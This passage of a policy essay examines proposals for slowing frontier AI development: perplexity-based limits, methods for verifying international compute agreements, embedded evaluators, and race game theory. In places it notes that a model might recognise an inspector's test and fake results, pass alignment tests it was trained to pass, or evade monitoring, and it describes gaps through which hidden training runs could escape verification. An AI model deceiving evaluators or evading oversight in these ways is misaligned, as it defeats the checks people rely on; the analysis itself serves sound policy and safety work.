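The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic is delaying one stage of training, not its research. During those six weeks, staff can keep testing algorithms and improving post-training, so the run will start later but with better methods. The delay may be worth more than the estimate suggests, because protecting the weights better against theft would be valuable even if the next model arrived on the original schedule. However, Lifland's group thinks the 14-day wait would gain more time, provided Anthropic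 kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

The first of OpenAI's two principles is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

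Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A company that proved its model harmless would therefore still have a reason to stop at the limit.

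The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that rises only with independent approval would still slow development. But he is probably right if the companies decide among themselves when to raise it, since they would all profit from a higher limit. Elsewhere, OpenAI has asked governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", which would at least take the decision away from the companies.

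OpenAI's chief scientist had already suggested a way to measure the limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity. He published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, although they show competitors where the company stands. Companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

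### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word). Suppose a passage continues "the cat slept", and the model had given those three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. Because there are three words, we take the cube root, which is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words.

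A better model might have given the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Its perplexity would be about 2.5, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

Researchers more often use the logarithm of perplexity, known as loss. In base 2, the first model's loss is 2 bits per word and the second's is about 1.3. Loss also measures how far a model can compress text. A computer would need 6 bits to store the three words with the first model's help, and 4 with the second's. Pachocki argues for tracking progress in compression because most AI techniques merely harness intelligence that comes from training a good compressor on a very large body of data.

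Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits. A better algorithm can let a company train a stronger model with the same number of chips, which lowers the model's perplexity but doesn't count against a compute cap. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around", as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Companies can also estimate a model's perplexity in advance by training smaller versions, so a limit could stop a large training run before it began.

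### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone.

His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining. Much of a model's skill at coding and problem-solving comes from reinforcement learning afterward, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026) reported the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

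| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The same problem appears across OpenAI's full curve, where loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase noted that pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3. A limit on loss would therefore have missed most of the progress in the earlier period but restricted much of the progress since.

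Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no downside, by training a model so that its loss looks worse but its abilities stay the same. The researcher Vladimir Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real words a probability of zero, but it could be extremely capable. Even honest companies would be hard to compare, since each measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

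Finally, a cap on pretraining could backfire by pushing companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to produce misaligned behavior. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. With perplexity held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. A cap would therefore have slowed progress by about half at most. Ivanov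 doesn't know whether this holds for the leading companies' models, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into post-training. Halving the speed of progress would still be a much larger slowdown than Anthropic has tried so far.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three: the capabilities of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

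These additions cover more of what people worry about, and a company would find it harder to manipulate all of them at once. But a finished model can only be tested after training, so limits based on such tests could stop a company from releasing or using a dangerous model, though not from creating one that thieves could steal. A sensible regime would probably use predicted loss or compute to decide which training runs need permission, and tests of the finished model to decide what the company may do with it.

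### How much time is needed

Amodei believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, and in his second essay he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland and his colleagues think getting the risks that low will take many years of slowdown. They doubt that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system.

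Much of this disagreement is about how far AI can speed up safety research. Noahpinion, an economics blog, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% in 5 to 7 days, while two human researchers managed 23% in a similar time. That supports Amodei's optimism, but the models could measure their progress on this problem, and nobody has a comparable measure of whether a system smarter than its developers will stay under control.

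By Lifland's estimates, Amodei's specific measures would produce less than a year of delay. Even a 90-day wait would delay the later milestone by only about five months. Reaching a year would require a longer wait or officials blocking models under the fifth principle, the part of the plan that depends most on judgment.

If Amodei is right about the time needed, a fairly modest international arrangement might be enough. American regulators and evaluators could handle most of the oversight, and the United States and China could agree on common tests and a few shared limits. He still needs an agreement of this kind, or export controls that hold China back, because he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. They would probably lose that lead if they slowed down alone for a year or two. There would be little time to build a new agency, so governments would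 have to rely mainly on existing institutions.

A slowdown of many years would need a permanent body that could survive changes of government, bring in other countries as they caught up, and tighten its own limits. At the rate of algorithmic progress Scher and colleagues estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost 60,000-fold in ten years, so a compute cap would be useless unless the body could keep lowering it or restrict research on algorithms.

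Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before any such body exists, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate a long international slowdown, perhaps similar to the MIRI agreement. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

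## How a body could check compliance

A long international slowdown would require each government to keep believing that the others were complying, and verification is how governments would gain that confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, surveys verification methods with the United States and China in mind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature and draws on interviews with 18 experts. Both assessments are fairly optimistic about what inspectors could eventually do, but much less so about what they could do next year.

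### What has to be verified

To enforce a limit on frontier training, inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, what they are being used for and how much compute each training run uses. To enforce a rule on recursive self-improvement, such as Amodei's waiting period, they would also need to know what research a company is doing internally and which models it is using for that research.

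Inspectors could not learn much about a company's compliance from its products. A developer can keep its most important model for internal use. It might also recognize when an inspector is testing a public model and fake the results.

Baker and colleagues therefore start with the chips, and treat them much as the IAEA treats uranium. A company or government declares how it has used its compute, and inspectors try to establish four things:

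- The declared models and their outputs were produced in the way the developer claims.
- The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable score on a safety test.
- The owners of known data centers have accounted for all the work done there.
- Nobody has a hidden data center, or a large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

If all four are true, nobody has used a large amount of compute to break the rules. A cheater would pick whichever of the four the inspectors checked least well, so verification is only as strong as the weakest of the four checks. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. To police smaller projects, inspectors would need more precise methods and might have to intrude on consumer computers.

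### Chip registries and data-center inspections

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking advanced chips to searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make these chips, while hidden data centers can be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. A registry could record new chips as they leave the factory. For chips already in use, it would have to rely on owners' declarations, which inspectors would then check.

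Sales records are unreliable if the paperwork behind them is false. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. That is around 5,000 chips at about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by MIRI's draft treaty. The case shows that investigators can catch smugglers, but thousands of chips can move before they do.

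Inspectors can check a registry by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Existing technology is enough for this, but the host must give permission. A chip could also report its own location. Servers at known places would send it signals and time the replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would show that the chip was nearby. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake its location.

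A count of the chips does not show what they are doing, and that is much harder to find out.

### Two training runs

A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 such chips, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 320.

At the same price per chip, the hardware costs about $1 billion for the larger run and $10 million for the smaller one. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the larger run needs 45 megawatts and the smaller one less than half a megawatt. The smaller load would not stand out among ordinary commercial buildings. By the MIRI drafters' estimates, intelligence services could probably find a new data center built for the larger run but would probably miss one built for the smaller.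 This is a problem for the drafters' own ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Time also matters. Spread over a year, the larger run needs only about 8,000 chips.

Even in data centers they know about, inspectors could miss a run that uses a small share of the chip time. The larger run would occupy 2% of OpenAI's 1.7 million or so H100 equivalents for 90 days, or all of them for less than two days. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the company's chip time over those 90 days. Ruling out the smaller run would require more than 99.98%. Most verification methods rely on samples and approximations, and Baker and colleagues warn that this may make small violations indistinguishable from statistical noise.

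More efficient training makes all of this harder. If the compute needed keeps falling to about a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will soon be much easier to train:

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
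| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 |

After four years, inspectors could enforce a fixed ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP as easily as today, but developers would need only about a hundredth of that compute to build an equally dangerous model. If governments lowered the threshold to keep up, then within just over a year inspectors would be looking for runs on fewer than 10,000 chips. The table's estimates are probably optimistic because they leave out faster chips and any speedup in algorithms research from AI systems.

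A system that counts chips would not detect some dangerous changes to a model, because they take almost no compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

### Monitoring the chips

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which use hardware. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, and a body could combine several in case one failed.

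The first layer is built into the chips. Some chips already have security features that allow only approved software to start, or that hide data even from the machine's owner. Engineers could extend these features to record a chip's work, and inspectors could analyze the record without seeing the developer's secrets. This would give the most complete view of what a chip had done. But each government would have to trust chips designed by the other side's companies, and owners might have to replace older chips that were not secure enough.

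Another layer is a network tap, a device that intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with the work the operator declared. Both sides could examine the device before installation. FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", is a related design that places a secure processor beside an AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it may communicate with. If someone tampered with the device, its enclosure could destroy the chip.

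Inspectors would use analog sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much work a data center did in total, then check whether the operator's declared jobs added up to that amount. To confirm that the declared jobs were real, they would rerun small parts of them and compare the results. If the records were genuine and accounted for nearly all the work, too little would be left over for a secret training run. But inspectors would need the developer's code and data to rerun a job, so they would have to do it in a data center that both governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

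They are more enthusiastic about a simpler idea that restricts chips instead of watching them. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights. Answering users' questions requires far less data to move between chips. A data center could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The owner could keep serving customers but could not efficiently train a large new model, and inspectors would not need to see any code. This could work well during a pause on large training runs. It would do less against recursive self-improvement, because AI agents that write code and plan experiments are existing models answering requests, which the slow connections would still allow.

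Cryptography may eventually help too. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system called FlashProve. A developer first commits to a particular model, in effect sealing a fingerprint of it, and can then prove mathematically that this model produced a given answer. Inspectors could use such proofs to confirm that a company was running the model it had submitted for safety tests. However, FlashProve is still a prototype, and producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as producing the answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Proving even one answer in a hundred would nearly double the computation needed to run the model. The proof also doesn't show how the company trained the model or whether it was running another one elsewhere.

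### Employees and intelligence agencies

The other three layers in the study by Baker and colleagues depend on people. A whistleblower program would let employees report violations to the verifying body confidentially, and would protect and perhaps reward them. Inspectors could also interview employees and compare their answers. These methods can reveal things that no sensor would detect, such as a decision to switch off a safety feature or to use a new model in research before its waiting period is over.

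Interviews work best when many people know about a violation. A training run on 32,000 chips would probably involve a large team and several suppliers, while a few loyal engineers might manage one on 320 chips. If the government was behind the violation, it could also choose those engineers carefully and threaten their families. Better lie-detection technology might make interviews more reliable, but governments could easily abuse it.

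National intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computers without the other side's permission. This is the only one of the six layers that a country could use against a state that refused all cooperation. But third countries may not believe an accusation without seeing the evidence, and an agency that publishes its evidence may lose the source. A country that discovers spies in its data centers may also conclude that they came to steal its models.

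Satellite images and public databases, like the one Krawec proposes, could help inspectors decide where to look. Baker and colleagues treat them only as supplements because these sources are easier to evade.

### What a body could use now

| Method | Readiness | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center inspections | Usable now | Permission from the host country |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Usable now | Protection from governments that want to silence witnesses |
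| National intelligence | Usable now | A way to convince other countries |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Physical access and monitoring |
| FlexHEG devices | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation on existing chips | Manufacturers and testing against skilled attackers |
| Network taps | Needs research; no date given | A reliable way to tell whether the intercepted data match the declared work |
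| Analog sensors and repeated jobs | Needs research; no date given | Tamper-proof enclosures, trusted data centers and tests for faked records |
| Monitoring built into chips | Basic features exist; secure versions need research | Designs that rival states can check, and chipmakers willing to adopt them |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. But they think countries could verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that determined states could get around the hardware layers until engineers have built working versions and tested them by attacking them. Neither study gives a date for a complete system.

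The six layers are also less independent than they appear. Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence can all fail if the same small group keeps its secret, and network taps and sensors both need trusted data centers to analyze what they collect. In practice, a body that opened in 2027 would rely on inspectors, informants and whatever intelligence its members chose to share. That might be enough to police a limit near 10²⁶ FLOP, at least for a year or two.

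### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing to AI inspectors today. In February and March 2026, evaluators examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Outside testing used to be much narrower. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models before release, but such tests show little about the research that produced a model.

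In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI published its own terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
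| Access | Similar to that of internal risk-assessment staff | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI may ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI may remove confidential information |

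Anthropic's terms look somewhat stronger, mainly because METR's access is so broad. OpenAI has admitted more organizations, which makes it less dependent on one small nonprofit. Both companies keep the right to decide what the public may read.

The first results show how much that right matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, the central question for pacing. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and to describe most of what was missing. It added that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain how to interpret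 the evidence.

Redactions had mattered much less in the pilot earlier that year, which was about misbehaving AI agents. This is probably because evidence of how a company does research so quickly is valuable to its competitors, whereas evidence that a model misbehaves may embarrass its developer. If so, outsiders will see the least when evaluators are checking a company's pace.

The access was still useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a conclusion that an evaluator who only wanted to please Anthropic would have left out.

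In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but this rule does not cover social ties.

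Gyges is right that METR has no power over Anthropic. It can publish a warning, but it can't stop a training run or make Anthropic let it stay. Only a law could change that, and Amodei has asked for one. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Such a proposal is needed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

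Even with a legal right of access, evaluators would still lack good tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to prove wrong, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that results are hard to compare when evaluators use different methods. It is easier to check whether a company waited 14 days before using a model than whether the model was safe to use.

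Even an excellent evaluator inside an American company would not reassure China because, as Landemore and Tang point out, the company engaged the evaluator. An international limit would probably be written in terms of compute and training, which Anthropic treats as commercially sensitive information. Anthropic also redacts evidence to avoid helping other developers, a concern that applies most strongly to Chinese developers. Chinese officials would also have to wonder whether there were projects the evaluators never saw, including any run by the US government.

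American officials would be just as skeptical of an evaluator invited in by a Chinese company. For the practice to work between states, each would need a say in choosing the other's evaluators, and the evaluators would need to follow the same rules in both countries.

### Secrecy, sovereignty and security

Governments and companies would resist such visits because an inspector who can tell whether a training run is legal may also learn how to copy it. AI companies' most valuable secrets are their models, algorithms and data, much of which fits on a disk. One proposed solution is to design checks that reveal only whether the developer is complying. In a secure part of a chip, a test could run on a model without the inspectors seeing the weights or the developer seeing the test questions. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack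 by a well-funded government. Until better chips exist, countries would have to choose between weaker checks and some risk of leaks.

The sovereignty objection is strongest for countries that own few chips. According to Gomes, the United States and China together host almost as many cloud regions with AI chips as the rest of the world combined. If monitoring hardware could also switch chips off, the countries that controlled it could shut down a hospital system or a university in another country. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. They would also limit verification to very large users of compute, which would exempt most countries at first, but fewer as efficiency gains pushed the threshold down. Gomes favors chip-level monitoring, but under a multilateral institution in which poorer countries have a voice. He prefers this to restricting access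 to AI models, which he thinks would drive people toward unsupervised ones.

Verification could also make AI development less secure. Network taps and other monitoring devices give hackers new ways in, and a list of the world's largest data centers would help anyone planning to attack them. The inspectors would be targets too. METR (2026) reported two incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a digital key and used it to run up charges on public AI models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a part it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

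An international body would attract more capable attackers, since it might hold evidence from every frontier developer. It could reduce this risk by analyzing data inside each data center and taking away only the conclusions. Both sides could also inspect its devices before installation. But its staff would still remember much of what they learned, and their governments might ask them about it when they returned.

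## The argument that no one can afford to slow down alone

Better verification is useful only if governments and companies would slow down once they could check on each other. Some say they would. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would probably support a universal pause, and Amodei agreed, saying, "I would prefer that." But Amodei added that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin*.

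The argument behind his remark has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever leads in AI gains a large advantage over everyone else.
2. Rivals are close enough behind to overtake anyone who slows down.
3. Nobody can see whether a rival is really holding back.
4. Nobody can enforce a promise to hold back.
5. Each company or country therefore keeps going, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

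People who are terrified of AI can accept this argument, and several of them run AI companies.

### A two-player example

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so they both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, sets out the case for racing in this form before arguing against it.

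The gap between 4 and 1 represents the first two premises: a lead is valuable, and a developer who slows down will lose it. Relaxing the other two lets A and B promise to hold back, with each having a probability p of catching the other if it cheats. If one catches the other cheating, it starts racing too, and the cheat gets 2. On average, a cheat gets 4(1 − p) + 2p, or 4 − 2p, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping its promise if p exceeds one half.

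Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation. The agreement doesn't need a court or a police force either, because the other side can punish cheating by starting to race again. But it has to respond quickly. If the cheating side gained enough ground before B reacted to end up with 3 instead of 2, it would be no worse off than if it had kept its promise, even if it were certain to be caught.

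A also has to consider that B might cheat. If A holds back while B cheats, A gets 2 if it notices and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 1 + p. That is less than the 2 it would get by racing from the start. When p is 0.75, A should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will do the same. When p is 0.6, it needs to think the chance is above two in three. Better detection reduces the trust an agreement requires, but some trust is necessary unless detection is perfect.

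### When both sides share the danger

The example so far leaves out the reason anyone wants to slow down. Suppose racing by either developer creates a risk of disaster for both, which lowers both payoffs by d whenever at least one of them races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1 − d, 4 − d |
| A races | 4 − d, 1 − d | 2 − d, 2 − d |

Once d is greater than 1, a developer that races alone gets less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If it expects its rival to hold back, it should therefore hold back too, even without inspectors. If it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because racing yields 2 − d and holding back yields only 1 − d.

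Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who doubts the other will go after a hare instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the dangers of a race to superintelligence are extreme enough to make it a trust dilemma. In the example, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is greater than 1/d. That threshold is two in three if d is 1.5, and one in four if d is 4.

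This dependence on expectations is the best reason to worry about talk of an AI race. An American official who keeps hearing that China will never slow down will think it less likely that it might. If her estimate of that chance falls below 1/d, she will favor racing, and Chinese officials who see this will conclude that the United States won't slow down either. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls the US-China race "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that such a race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the rivals to cooperate on safety research, which would give each even less reason to trust the other.

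Changing the way people talk would do little in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever it expects its rival to do. The objection is strong only if leaders already think the danger is great enough that they would do better to hold back than to race alone.

Even a great danger does not deter a developer that expects its rival to race anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as both sides could retaliate. In an AI race, if the leader lost control of its system, a country that had held back would suffer the same disaster as everyone else, and if the leader kept control, it could dominate that country.

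That conclusion assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each racer adds d, so the total danger is 2d when both race. A developer facing a racing rival then gets 1 − d by holding back and 2 − 2d by racing. Once d exceeds 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does. The truth is probably in between, with a second racer adding some risk, but perhaps less than the first.

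Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work through a fuller version for two states. They assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. They also vary the gap between the states, the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The results fall into four groups:

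- Both states pause, because each thinks a catastrophe would be too costly to risk.
- Both race, because each fears its rival's victory more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, as in the stag hunt.
- The leader pauses, but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving toward a pause because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper relies largely on expert statements and opinion polls, which are only indirect evidence of what a president or general secretary believes, and the outcome in the model depends on those leaders' beliefs.

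*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. The firms race when the danger is low and pace themselves without government intervention when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

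A firm loses less by pausing in this model than in the two-player example, because it can start again when its rival catches up. Each firm also knows that if it abandons the pause, the other may race too. Competition therefore forces each firm to keep going only if the danger is small relative to the profits, or if the firms expect the worst of each other.

### Why more information can increase the danger

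In one of the first formal models of an AI race, openness could do harm, although the argument's third premise suggests that it would help. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

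The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", e. At an enmity of 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). With two teams, µ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), s is 1, so both teams take every precaution.

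If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety level at the size of its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more chooses to be perfectly safe.

For µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

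| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make matters worse, as expected. Surprisingly, information has a small effect with five teams but a large one with two.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports behavioral evidence that also supports this argument. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponents had done in the previous round. Players in a laboratory game have far less at stake than the head of an AI company, but executives would plausibly also take more risks if they learned they were losing.

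In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot make agreements. An inspector would therefore have no promises to check, and teams can use information only to decide how much risk to take to win. For this reason, the model doesn't show that an oversight body should withhold information from everyone. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements.

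Secrecy looks worse once developers can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm decides when to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point because each knows the other will follow, but if they learn of it too slowly, they may never stop.

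A body that monitors progress should therefore be careful about what it publishes. Members need to know whether each developer is keeping to its limit. They have much less need for a ranking that shows the second-placed company it is three weeks behind. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are closer to a ranking than to a report on compliance. The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, though, because announcing that a company has reached a capability limit also reveals how capable its models are.

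Somewhat better monitoring can make agreement harder. Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* that when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can tempt each one to wait until it has seen the other stop. Agreement then breaks down, and it recovers only if detection gets faster still. A common stopping date might reduce that temptation, since neither firm would be asked to stop first.

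### How much a lead is worth

The first premise is probably the most important, because there is little reason to race without a large prize. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), of the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argue for it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect fully automated AI research to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. The leading country could then invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and perhaps even disable its rivals' nuclear forces.

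In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt this. Progress may stay gradual enough for rivals to keep up. A rival could also steal the leading model, and they think China very likely could do so at current levels of security. And nuclear powers could probably protect their weapons well enough to retaliate, even against a country with much better AI.

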